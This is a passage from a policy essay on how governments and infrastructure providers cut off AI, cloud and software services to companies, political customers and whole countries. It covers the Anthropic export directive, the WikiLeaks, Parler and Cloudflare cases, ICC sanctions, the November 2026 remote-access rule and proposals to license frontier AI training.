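Outsiders can't easily test either side's account. Only Anthropic knew how much it could find out about its customers. It might have been able to keep serving a few organizations that already check their staff's citizenship, as many defense contractors do. Switching off access for everyone was the safest way to obey, but it also made the disruption caused by the order as visible as possible. Only the government knew how serious it thought the bypass was and whether it had considered a narrower remedy. Export officials can notify a single company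 by letter without publishing their reasons, so the recipient often becomes the main public source. The public learned of the 2022 limits on Nvidia's AI chip sales to China from Nvidia's own filing.

A court would probably have acted too late to help against the June restrictions, which lasted 18 days. Lin's preliminary injunction, though fast by legal standards, came 27 days after Trump's post and 17 days after Anthropic sued. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also exempts decisions made under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law behind several of Anthropic's successful claims in California. A company could still argue that an export order violated its constitutional rights.

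Anthropic kept its model weights under the directive and could still run other models on the chips it rents. Its customers did not have the weights, so they immediately lost the use of the disabled models. Someone running a downloaded open-weight model on their own hardware would not have been affected. For a newspaper or an opposition party that relied on one of the disabled models, an 18-day outage could cover the end of an election campaign.

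### Security or politics

The government had a real security interest in the contract dispute. No army wants to discover during an operation that a supplier objects, and the January memorandum applied the same clause to every AI vendor. These facts are enough to explain why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude and keep it out of weapons systems, and Anthropic had offered to help it do so.

The security of weapons systems was no reason to stop the housing finance regulator from using a chatbot, or to forbid a military contractor from using Claude for unrelated work. The government also kept working with Anthropic while treating it as a threat. In April, senior White House officials discussed collaboration on Mythos, an Anthropic model with uses in cyber defense, and Lin's order cites news reports that the National Security Agency had begun deploying it. A desire to punish the company publicly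 explains these facts better. The posts, which called Anthropic "radical left" and accused it of arrogance, support this explanation.

The motive for the June directive is harder to judge. A bypass of safeguards on a powerful model is an ordinary security concern, and the government lifted the order in less than three weeks. Officials who mainly wanted to hurt the company could have delayed the approval for longer. But a ban based on nationality is an odd remedy for a bypass, because an American could misuse it just as easily, though export law may have been the quickest tool available. The timing also invites suspicion, since the Pentagon and Anthropic had filed further briefs in the D.C. Circuit only eight days earlier. The best test would be how officials treat a similar bypass at a developer on good terms with the White House.

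Neither episode amounts to entrenchment. Anthropic kept its property and went on criticizing the government, and officials complied with Lin's injunction. But a ruler with worse intentions could reuse both methods, and the D.C. Circuit's reading of FASCSA would make one of them easier to use. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* says the government may now be able to use the law against domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what it wants.

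### Who held the government back

Lin was the only official who clearly stopped any of these measures. Congress received Hegseth's incomplete notices and did not ask for more information. Multiple executive agencies complied with the president's post before any formal finding existed. Outside government, 149 former judges backed Anthropic in court, as did employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. These supporters could make the government's conduct look worse but could not block it.

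Lin's injunction probably mattered more to Anthropic's survival than the D.C. Circuit's later ruling against it. The company had estimated that all the measures together would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its defense-related revenue and reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers had contacted it with doubts. The government later cited the company's revenue growth between April and June as proof that it had suffered little. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was in force by then, but the company grew even though the FASCSA exclusion was also in force. An AI developer can apparently survive the loss of one large government customer, but is much less likely to survive if its cloud providers and business customers also have to leave.

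Anthropic's refusal did not stop the Pentagon from getting AI on terms it could accept. Hegseth had told Amodei that other vendors had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced a deal within hours of the break. This complicates the earlier argument that more owners mean a better chance of refusal. A government that needs only one willing supplier fails only if all *n* developers refuse. If each refuses with probability *q*, the chance of that is *q*ⁿ, or about 0.2 percent with five developers and *q* again at 0.3. Having many owners therefore helps keep some computing power out of a ruler's hands but does very little to stop the ruler from finding a supplier.

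Public punishment of one developer can also lower *q* for the others. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared the same treatment without any findings or process. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies warned that the measures would discourage open debate about how AI might be misused.

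## Cutoffs of political customers by cloud and service providers

Amazon and Google kept supplying Anthropic with chips in 2026, although Hegseth had told military contractors to stop doing business with it. Smaller political customers have often fared worse. Since 2010, internet companies have dropped a publisher of leaked documents, a social network popular with Trump's supporters and several extremist sites. None of the dropped customers trained large AI models, but like most AI developers, they depended on machines that someone else controlled.

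### What an online service depends on

When someone opens a newspaper's website, the browser looks up the domain name in the domain name system (DNS) to get a numerical address. It then sends a request to a hosting company's servers, often through a security company that filters out attacks. The registrar, which sold the newspaper its domain name, has to keep the name active. A newspaper that sells subscriptions or offers a phone app also needs a payment company and the app stores of Apple and Google. Matthew Prince, who runs the website security company Cloudflare, counts 11 links in the chain from author to browser in *Why We Terminated Daily Stormer*, leaving out payments and app stores.

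A politician banned from a social network can still publish on a website. If the hosting company drops the website, every page and account goes offline, and the owner has to move the data and software to new servers. The lower layers of internet infrastructure also tend to have fewer companies. There are thousands of web hosts, but only a few networks can absorb the largest denial-of-service attacks, which flood a site with traffic from many machines until it fails. A single company, Verisign, runs the registry of all .com names.

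### WikiLeaks, 2010

WikiLeaks began publishing secret American diplomatic cables in late November 2010 and moved its site to Amazon's cloud when attackers flooded its host with traffic. On November 30, staff of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, chaired by Joe Lieberman, questioned Amazon about WikiLeaks, according to the Kyiv Post's *Amazon blocks out WikiLeaks, but denies US pressure*. The next morning Amazon told Lieberman's staff that it had stopped hosting the site, PBS NewsHour's *WikiLeaks Booted by Amazon, But Site Lives On* (2010) reported. Lieberman urged other hosts to refuse WikiLeaks too.

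Amazon denied that either a government inquiry or the attacks had prompted the decision. In a statement that appears in Talking Points Memo's *Amazon*, the company attributed it to violations of its terms of service. Amazon argued that WikiLeaks did not own the rights to the documents and that publishing them could endanger people such as human rights workers. WikiLeaks replied that this did not match the public record, according to *WikiLeaks accuses 'cowardly' Amazon of lying* (2010).

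A senator cannot order a company to drop a customer, and no evidence has emerged that anyone in government gave such an order. The danger to people named in the cables was also a serious concern. But Amazon acted within about a day of hearing from the committee, so the committee's questions probably at least prompted the company to look at a customer it had left alone.

WikiLeaks moved back to European servers and was available again the same day. EveryDNS, an American company that directed visitors to wikileaks.org, then gave 24 hours' notice that it would end service, saying that attacks on WikiLeaks threatened its other customers. The address stopped working on the night of December 2. WikiLeaks switched to a Swiss address, and within days volunteers had set up hundreds of mirrors, or complete copies of the site on other servers. Mirroring worked well because the archive was a set of finished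 files, so each copy could serve readers without a central machine.

The payment companies did more lasting damage. PayPal, Visa and Mastercard stopped processing donations that December, and WikiLeaks said a year later that the blockade had cost it 95 percent of its revenue.

### Parler, 2021

Parler was a social network with 15 million accounts and few rules about what its users could post. It had rented servers from Amazon since 2018. After Trump's supporters attacked the Capitol on January 6, 2021, Apple and Google removed Parler from their app stores. On January 9 Amazon announced it would suspend Parler's account at 11:59 p.m. the next day, because the network could not control posts that encouraged violence. Parler admitted to a backlog of 26,000 such posts. Amazon offered to preserve Parler's data and help move it elsewhere, but by the morning of January 11 the network was offline.

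Parler sued that day, but Judge Barbara Rothstein of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington refused to order Amazon to restore service (*Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2021). Parler relied on a clause that let either side end the contract if the other failed to fix a serious breach within 30 days. The next clause let Amazon end the contract "immediately upon notice" whenever it had the right to suspend service, and any breach by Parler gave Amazon that right. Parler didn't deny that some posts broke Amazon's rules.

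Parler also alleged that Amazon had conspired to help Twitter, which carried similar posts. Rothstein found almost no evidence of this, and Amazon didn't yet host Twitter's main feed. She noted that free speech was not at issue, because the First Amendment restrains only governments. She accepted that going out of business could be irreparable harm, but Parler had conceded that money could compensate for much of the damage. She also thought ordering Amazon to host violent posts so soon after the riot would be against the public interest.

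The ruling came on January 21, ten days after Parler sued. By then Parler had a bare-bones web page that relied on a Russian-owned service, according to Rosenblatt (2021), in *Parler loses early legal battle*. It reopened on February 15 with a small hosting company in Los Angeles, after being offline for the five weeks when the most people wanted to join. During that time its board fired the chief executive. Apple let the app back into its store in May, but Google did not until September 2022.

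Amazon cut off Parler while Trump was still president, so those in power were not using the company to silence their opponents. But the judge would have read the contract the same way if Parler had belonged to the opposition and an official had quietly asked Amazon to look for breaches, which a network with millions of users will nearly always contain.

### Cloudflare's three removals

In August 2017, Cloudflare dropped the Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi site that had already lost its registrar, GoDaddy. GoDaddy had given the site 24 hours to find another provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare Removes Neo-Nazi Site From DDoS Mitigation Service*. Cloudflare's terms let it drop any customer at its sole discretion. Its CEO, Matthew Prince, decided to act after the site claimed that Cloudflare secretly shared its ideology. He told his staff that he had woken up in a bad mood, and added,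 "No one should have that power," according to Fox Business' *Cloudflare Axes Daily Stormer, But Acknowledges Slippery Slope*.

Cloudflare did not host the Daily Stormer, but it sped up the site's pages and protected them from attacks. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, had once thought that dropping a customer would only make its pages slower and easier to attack, but attacks had grown so large that an unpopular site without protection would go offline. The first people who asked him to drop the Daily Stormer were hackers who wanted to attack it. If a company gives in to such requests, it lets criminals decide what stays online. Prince called for due process, meaning public rules and decisions by courts and legislators rather than companies. Fortune (2017) reported that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that others would soon use the same tactics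 against people with very different opinions.

In August 2019, Cloudflare dropped 8chan, a forum where the man suspected of killing 20 people in El Paso appeared to have posted a manifesto, on the same day it gave notice. Cloudflare's *Terminating Service for 8Chan* acknowledged that the Daily Stormer had quickly returned through a competitor and boasted of having more readers than ever. It predicted that 8chan would do the same, but 8chan took about three months to return, under a new name. A customer that changes supplier also depends on the new supplier's suppliers. 8chan's replacement security company rented servers from Voxility, which withdrew them within a day.

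Cloudflare then tried to give up this power. In August 2022, Prince and Starzak wrote in *Cloudflare's abuse policies & approach* that after both removals, many more authoritarian governments had asked the company to drop human rights groups, often quoting Cloudflare's own justification. They compared protection from attack to telephone service, which a telephone company does not cut off because a caller is racist. They thought hosting was different because a host stores the content.

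Cloudflare made its first exception to the new policy after three days, when it blocked Kiwi Farms, a forum known for harassing people. The forum's users had begun making threats that Cloudflare considered an immediate danger to life. In *Blocking Kiwifarms*, Prince called the block "dangerous" and said that the police were moving too slowly and that no legal procedure existed for such emergencies. Kiwi Farms later returned through other suppliers.

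The ADL, an American group that fights antisemitism, argues that Cloudflare's neutrality keeps violent extremists online, and contrasts the company with Amazon, whose rules expressly ban incitement. Cloudflare does make an exception to its neutrality for anyone under sanctions, whom it refuses to serve, so a government that can sanction a political opponent can get it cut off without persuading the company.

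### The International Criminal Court

On February 6, 2025, President Trump ordered sanctions against people involved in the International Criminal Court's investigations of Americans and allies such as Israel. The sanctions first applied to the prosecutor, Karim Khan. The court sits in The Hague but used American software for most of its work. An American company that helped a sanctioned person risked a fine of $1 million, and its staff risked up to 20 years in prison.

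Court staff told the Associated Press that Microsoft canceled Khan's email address and that he moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service (Quell, 2025, *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work*). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, replied in June that the company had not stopped or suspended its services to the court. According to Techzine, Microsoft said it had stayed in contact with the court while Khan's account was being disconnected. Microsoft also said it had made the decision in consultation with the court and had since changed its policies (Satariano and Smialek, 2025).

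The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Microsoft denied cutting off the court as a whole, while the staff described one man losing his account. It is unclear whether Microsoft or the court's own administrators disconnected him, and whether the court agreed freely. Either way, a company facing criminal penalties would have had a strong reason to ask for the disconnection.

The court responded by backing up its evidence and looking for other suppliers. In October 2025 it confirmed that it would replace Microsoft Office with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German government. Dutch ministers talked to the court's suppliers to discourage them from going further than the sanctions required. These measures addressed only part of the problem, according to *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*. The prosecutor's office still manages evidence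 with cloud software from Relativity, a Chicago company, under a five-year contract from 2022.

Moving to a European supplier did not always help. ProcoliX, a Dutch cloud and secure email provider, gave up its contracts with the court in September 2026, according to the Russian technology site CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе* (2026). According to CNews' *Больше никакой Америки* (2026), the court's draft 2027 budget sets aside more than €1 million to keep its computer systems running, partly by moving to services outside American jurisdiction, and the court may also draw on a €10 million reserve fund.

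On October 9, 2026, the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court itself. Licenses still allow many dealings with the court, and the broadest expires on April 7, 2027, according to The National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself*. A separate license covers email, web hosting and video calls. Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty* quotes the legal scholar Peter Harrell, who thinks Washington wanted to avoid giving Europeans another reason to leave American suppliers. It is less clear whether the license also covers software for managing evidence. The court can petition the US Treasury to remove it from the sanctions list, according to the State Department notice reprinted in Tulsa Today's *International Criminal Court Sanctions* (2026), but the US government can also tighten the licenses. Eight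 governments, including those of Germany, France, Japan and the United Kingdom, issued a joint statement backing the court, according to The Jewish Press' *US Sanctions Entire International Criminal Court in The Hague* (2026).

In August 2026 the US State Department designated Autistici/Inventati, an Italian collective that hosted websites and email for activists, as a terrorist organization, accusing it of running infrastructure for violent far-left groups. Italy has not designated it. Cybernews reports that the collective lost its PayPal account, its domain name and its Italian bank account, and announced days later that it was shutting down. The groups that used its servers then had to find new hosts themselves.

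### Microsoft and the right to refuse

A company can also cut off a government customer. On August 6, 2025, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls gathered through mass surveillance. Microsoft announced a review on August 15 and disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services on September 25.

Microsoft's terms banned mass surveillance of civilians, but the company had also promised not to look at its customers' data. *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) explains that investigators therefore examined only Microsoft's own records, such as accounts and emails, which supported parts of The Guardian's story. Smith credited The Guardian with having sources whose information Microsoft could not get itself. The cutoff did not affect Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel. The Guardian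 reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of Microsoft's Dutch data center within days of the August article, so the cutoff may not have hurt the unit much.

Smith wrote that Microsoft, like every company, decides what to offer its customers. This right matters for entrenchment because it lets a provider refuse to serve a secret police force as well as a neo-Nazi forum. Anthropic relied on much the same freedom when it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance. A law requiring cloud companies to serve every lawful customer would protect an opposition party, but if it also covered government agencies, it would remove a possible check on the ruler.

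American law generally lets a provider drop a customer over its political views, but officials may not coerce the provider into doing so. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously let the gun group sue a New York regulator who had allegedly pressured insurers to drop it because of its political views. But the customer has to prove the pressure, which is difficult when the provider denies it, as Amazon did in 2010. A rule requiring notice and time to export data before a cutoff would burden providers much less than a duty to serve everyone. It would need an exception for emergencies like the one Prince described, and a provider under pressure could misuse that exception.

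### Who decided, and how long recovery took

| Customer | Who decided | Pressure | Notice | Appeal | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiLeaks | Amazon | Questions from a Senate committee | Unclear | None used | Hours |
| Parler | Amazon | Outrage after the Capitol riot | About a day | Court refused help after 10 days | 5 weeks |
| Daily Stormer | Cloudflare's chief executive | Hackers, public anger | None known | None | Quick |
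| 8chan | Cloudflare | Mass shooting | Hours | None | About 3 months |
| Kiwi Farms | Cloudflare | Threats to life, public campaign | None known | None | Weeks, with interruptions |
| Court's prosecutor | Disputed | US sanctions | Unclear | Petition to US Treasury | New email provider; court still changing suppliers |
| Israeli unit | Microsoft | Press reports, employees | 7 weeks after first report | Talks with Microsoft | Data reportedly moved before the cutoff |
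| Autistici/Inventati | Payment company, bank and others | US terrorism designation | None known | Petition to US Treasury | Shut down |

The customers that recovered quickly had simple needs or plenty of alternatives. Money mattered less than one might expect, since WikiLeaks recovered faster than the richer Parler. Sanctions are harder to escape than a provider's own decision to cut off a customer, because they threaten every supplier at once, including some foreign ones that American law may not directly bind. But they are harder to use against an American party, because the emergency powers behind most of them require a foreign interest. An official could still threaten an American party's suppliers without legal authority, as Hegseth did.

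### Whether a customer could move rented AI compute

An opposition party cut off from a commercial chatbot could switch to a competitor in an afternoon, although it would lose any customized version of the old model. It would lose access to closed models altogether only if every other developer also refused to serve it.

A party that runs an open-weight model on rented chips has more to move, but the files are not the main obstacle. A model with a trillion weights, stored at half a byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes, which can be copied in under seven minutes at 10 gigabits per second. A 100-terabyte archive of, for example, leaked documents or voter records would take about 22 hours, slightly less than the notice Parler got. The party has to finish copying before the provider closes its account, so a party that expects trouble should keep a current copy elsewhere.

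AI chips would be harder to replace than ordinary servers. A small hosting company could run Parler on ordinary servers, but each copy of a 500-gigabyte model needs a server with about eight data-center AI chips, and a whole campaign would need many such servers. Few companies rent out these chips in quantity, and those that do may have already promised them to other customers. If, for illustration, each provider independently had a 10 percent chance of accepting the party, the party would have an 88 percent chance of finding at least one among 20 providers but only a 41 percent chance among five. Pressure on the whole industry would make every provider less likely to accept at the same time.

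Training a model would be the hardest work to move to another provider. Developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights partway through training, so a cutoff need not destroy their progress. But they would still have to find thousands of connected chips, and engineers would need time to adapt the software to a different network or type of chip. A developer that lost its provider two months before an election would probably have to use its last checkpoint for the campaign.

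Volunteers could help run a model but could do little to help train one. The mirrors that kept WikiLeaks online worked because a reader needs only one copy of a page, and volunteers with suitable chips could likewise each run a copy of an open-weight model. A party could also buy a few machines, which no cloud company could switch off. It would still depend on an electricity supplier and an internet provider, and to offer the model to the public it would need a domain name and protection from attacks.

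## Denial of cloud, software and AI models to whole countries

Sanctions and export controls can cut off every customer in a country at once, including people the government never meant to target. American companies have cut off whole countries from design software, code hosting and business cloud services, and since 2024 from AI models as well. The stated purpose has nearly always been foreign security, but to comply, companies have had to learn how to identify the forbidden users among millions and block them.

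### How an order becomes a cutoff

The order usually names a government, a list of companies or a type of technology, and a software company's lawyers then decide which customers it covers. American sanctions law encourages them to be cautious, because a company can owe a civil penalty for serving a prohibited customer even if it did not know who the customer was. In 2019 the maximum was about $300,000 per violation, or twice the value of the transaction if that was higher. If regulators imposed $300,000 for every violation, a company earning $600 a year from a subscription would lose money on average by serving a customer with more than a 1 in 500 chance of being prohibited. In practice, regulators miss many violations and rarely impose the maximum. But no regulator fines a company for dropping a lawful customer, so the company has little reason to take the risk when the order's wording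 is unclear.

Adobe, which makes Photoshop, went well beyond the text of US sanctions on Venezuela. On August 5, 2019, President Trump froze the Venezuelan government's property in the United States and barred Americans from dealing with that government. The order covered state companies and anyone acting for the government, but it did not ban business with ordinary Venezuelans. On October 7 Adobe announced that it would deactivate all accounts in the country on October 28. This included the accounts of illustrators and newsrooms that opposed President Maduro. Adobe first claimed that the order prevented it from giving refunds, but took that back within days. On October 28 it announced that it had a US government license to keep serving Venezuela.

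Users of GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, waited much longer for a reversal. In July 2019 it restricted accounts in Iran, Syria and Crimea. Users there lost their private projects and paid features but could still use public projects. Some complained that they had received no warning and could not download their own code. GitHub obtained a license for Iran in January 2021. It restored broader access in Syria only in September 2025, after the United States had eased its sanctions. Neither change covered Crimea.

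Nat Friedman, GitHub's chief executive at the time, said the restrictions depended on where people were, not their nationality. But location is a crude test. In December 2018 the messaging company Slack closed the accounts of people living in Canada and elsewhere, apparently only because they had logged in while visiting Iran. It then apologized.

This caution can defeat the purpose of the sanctions. In September 2022, when Iran's government restricted the internet during mass protests, the US Treasury widened a general license so that companies could offer Iranians more communication tools, and the cloud services behind them, without asking first. The Treasury wanted protesters to have the kind of software that companies had been withholding.

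### Russia and an Indian refinery

Microsoft and Amazon restricted sales in Russia before the law required them to. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Microsoft suspended new sales on March 4, 2022, and Amazon's cloud stopped accepting new customers from Russia and Belarus four days later. Most existing customers kept their services. In December 2023 the European Union banned the supply of business management and industrial design software to Russian companies and the Russian government, with a transition period that ended on March 20, 2024. Microsoft told business customers that it would suspend dozens of cloud products by that date, then gave them until the end of the month. A similar American ban took effect in September 2024. Russian companies therefore had two years to prepare to lose services they already used, far longer than Adobe's customers had in Venezuela.

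On July 22, 2025, Microsoft cut off the email and Teams accounts of Nayara Energy, which runs one of India's largest refineries and is 49 percent owned by the Russian state oil company Rosneft. The European Union had sanctioned Nayara four days earlier, but neither India nor the United States, where Microsoft is based, had done so. Nayara switched to an Indian email provider and sued in the Delhi High Court, arguing that it had paid for its licenses and could not reach its own data. Microsoft had restored the services by July 30, two days after Nayara announced the suit, so the court never had to decide whether the cutoff was lawful.

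Nayara had advantages that a programmer in Tehran lacked. It could afford lawyers, Microsoft had a large business in India to protect, and the Indian government had an obvious interest in keeping a major refinery running. A customer seems much more likely to win a quick reversal if a court with jurisdiction over the provider will hear the case.

### AI developers block Chinese users

OpenAI never listed China as a supported country, but Chinese developers used its models through its API, which lets other software send requests to a model. In June 2024 OpenAI warned that it would block API traffic from unsupported places starting July 9. Alibaba, Zhipu and other Chinese companies quickly offered free usage and help switching to their own models. Microsoft kept selling OpenAI's models to eligible business customers in China through its own cloud, which suggests that no law required OpenAI's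 block.

Anthropic changed the test from location to ownership in September 2025. It barred any organization, wherever it operated, that was more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions such as China. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore lost access even if it employed only Singaporeans. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that the companies could use Anthropic's models to improve their own. The US export directive of June 2026 went further by making access depend on each user's nationality.

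### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Blocking access to American models did not stop Chinese companies from training their own on American chips. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that after US rules restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, those companies rented capacity in data centers outside China, including in Southeast Asia. On November 15, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, announced a rule intended to prevent companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

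The rule took effect on November 19, 2026, the day the Federal Register published it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* reported a 90-day delay, but the 90 days are a grace period for data centers that already serve the restricted customers, and it ends in mid-February 2027. Because this is an interim final rule, it already applies even though the public can comment on it until January 19, 2027.

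The rule requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere outside the United States if the supplier knows that the site gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance". BIS rates each chip by multiplying the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on, then adds up the ratings of all the chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 Nvidia H100s exceed the limit, as do 223 of the newer B300s. The limit is less than 1 percent of the compute that the largest single site held in August 2024.

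The restrictions apply to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or in "Country Group D:5". This list of countries under a US arms embargo contains China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China. The limit applies to the access these companies receive, whatever the size of the data center, and sites that share work over a network count as one data center. Systems that only rank or recommend products and content are exempt, provided that the supplier reports the arrangement. A Chinese shopping app can therefore keep renting chips to recommend products, but not to generate new content.

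Chip suppliers must find out who their customers' customers are. According to National Law Review, a supplier must obtain the data center's own checks on whether anyone from a restricted country owns or controls its clients. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a violation unless the supplier resolves the doubt first. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that a license is also necessary when a permitted customer uses the chips to train models for a restricted company.

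If a foreign data center starts using chips for restricted customers above the limit, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs its permission, even if the chips left the United States years ago (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). A company in Malaysia may therefore need a US license to serve some customers with chips it owns outright. American officials can't switch the chips off, but they can block the company from buying more.

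BIS also claims that some of these rentals were already illegal. A 2023 rule required a license to export advanced chips "for an entity" based in China, and BIS now reads this as covering any data center where such a company used more than half of the compute. It has asked violators to report themselves. Nvidia had set almost the same threshold earlier in November, when it told data center operators that 51 percent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware. The new limit is much stricter for large sites. Under the older test, a data center with 50,000 H100s could have rented 25,000 of them to a Chinese company, but it can now rent it only 757 without risking its supply of new chips.

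A separate part of the rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their intended use. BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high, and the Commerce Secretary can add more countries. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the United Arab Emirates faces a similar requirement, with an exception for preapproved organizations. In the five countries, companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States need no license, although their suppliers must file monthly reports. Amazon can therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian cloud company, which would leave more of the region's compute with owners whom an American president can pressure. Trump's threatened tax on foreign data centers would counteract this effect.

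The rule also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and no one ever enforced. That rule would have set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips. Its text, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, also placed a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models, which the rescission removes. The older rule would have let each customer buy 26.9 million units of processing performance a year without a license, more than twice the new limit.

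### Whether BIS had the authority

Before this rule, BIS had told cloud companies that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its powers to cloud access, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) concludes from this history that it is unclear whether BIS can legally impose every part of the rule.

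The government's best answer is that most of the rule regulates hardware. According to BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026), the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS restrict exports and transfers of an item because of its end use. Renting computing time to a Chinese company could count as an end use. That argument works well for a new shipment of chips, but less well for a data center that bought its chips lawfully and is only continuing to serve an existing customer. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify the prohibition that would make the 90-day licenses necessary. A foreign operator might still prefer to comply, because a lawsuit could take years and the operator's next order of chips depends on the agency it would be suing.

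The administration also made the rule in an unusual way. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. WilmerHale takes the announcement's wording as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule, which would mean the White House went ahead despite doubts at BIS, the specialist agency.

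### What targeted countries built, and how far sovereign AI can go

Russia responded to the cutoffs with a March 2022 decree that barred state bodies from using foreign software in critical infrastructure from January 2025. This forced them to buy from domestic suppliers, including Yandex's cloud business. China had more domestic technology to build on than Russia, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights.

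These efforts are part of a wider push for "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country can run without another government's permission. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that all but a handful of states can achieve this only in part. They estimate that the cost of the most advanced models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, a government that could pay for one frontier training run in 2026 could pay for only between an eighth and a forty-third of one in 2029 on the same budget. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries pool their money, but the pool would have to grow as fast as the costs.

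Running a model that someone else trained takes much less hardware than training one. At half a byte per weight, Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so one copy needs at least 18 H100s, and 757 H100s could hold 42 copies. Woodward and Rogoyski think small and middle powers can control inference, data and deployment. They would combine that control with negotiated guarantees of access to foreign models and investment in local talent and basic cybersecurity.

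They also warn that relying on open-weight models is more politically exposed than people assume. No one can withdraw a model that a government has already downloaded, but Chinese companies publish most of the best open-weight models and could stop. The downloaded copy would then fall further behind the frontier each month. American companies also design most of the chips needed to run it. Designing chips at home would not fully remove this dependence, because the November rule also tightens controls on the factories that make advanced chips for foreign designers. Holland & Knight notes that designers in some friendly countries, including Israel, cannot qualify for the rule's "authorized" status.

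How urgently a country needs its own models is also debatable. Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that the danger is mostly in the future, since basic security failings still account for most successful cyberattacks. A ministry that lost access to a foreign chatbot tomorrow could probably manage, but it would be in more trouble if AI were already running its cyber defense.

Sovereign AI protects a country from foreign governments, but it does not protect citizens from their own. A Russian newspaper that moves from Amazon's cloud to Yandex's is safe from American sanctions but within reach of the Russian police. Foreign suppliers can be a refuge for an opposition, and a ruler who wants to ban them can present the ban as protection against foreign cutoffs, which the events of 2019 to 2026 showed to be a real risk.

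### Sorting users at home

Each of these cutoffs depended on a way of telling forbidden customers from permitted ones.

| Test | Example | What the company must know | Likely mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | GitHub, 2019 | Internet address, billing details | Travelers and exiles |
| Nationality | Export directive, June 2026 | Citizenship of every user | Everyone, if the company cannot check |
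| Majority ownership | Anthropic, 2025 | Shareholders up to the ultimate parent | Local staff of foreign-owned companies |
| Headquarters or control | Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Who controls each customer, and whom it serves | Customers who cannot prove who controls them |
| Named target | Nayara, 2025 | The sanctions list | Workers and suppliers of the target |

None of these tests directly identifies a political opponent, and American law gives officials no general power to ban a domestic party from buying cloud services. National Law Review explains that the November rule does not cover compute rented in an American data center either, because the chips there have not been exported.

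Once a company has a system for checking customers against a list, though, adding names takes little work. The tests for ownership and control are probably the easiest to adapt for use against political organizations, because these often depend on donors. An official could claim that a newspaper with a foreign benefactor, or a campaign group that accepts money from abroad, is under foreign control. Russia's law on "foreign agents" has worked much like this since 2012. Even a rule aimed only at foreigners can require companies to identify everyone. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. To do that, the companies would first have to find out which customers were foreign.

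The presumption in the November rule would be especially dangerous in a domestic law. If a cloud company had to treat missing information as proof of foreign control, it would have to drop any customer that refused to name its donors. Many opposition groups keep those names secret because they expect the government to target their donors.

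## Licensing of frontier AI training and its use for political gatekeeping

An American president has no general power to stop a newspaper, political party or company from training an AI model in the United States or offering it to the public, but a licensing law could create one. Developers, senators and researchers have proposed such laws since 2023 because they fear the most capable models could help criminals build weapons, or could escape their makers' control. Such a law would also let a ruler decide who may have a powerful model.

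### From registration to approval

Licensing proposals draw on four requirements that give officials very different amounts of power. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how one could develop into the next. Developers would first notify the government of a large training run, then submit a risk assessment, and eventually wait for approval, as companies do before a rocket launch. Officials could also require approval before release, based on independent tests.

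| Requirement | What the developer must do | What officials can stop | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Identify itself and its models | Nothing directly | Part of a 2023 Senate framework |
| Reporting | Disclose training runs, test results or accidents | Nothing directly | California's law, in force since January 2026 |
| Approval before release | Wait before offering the model to others | Public use | China's filing system |
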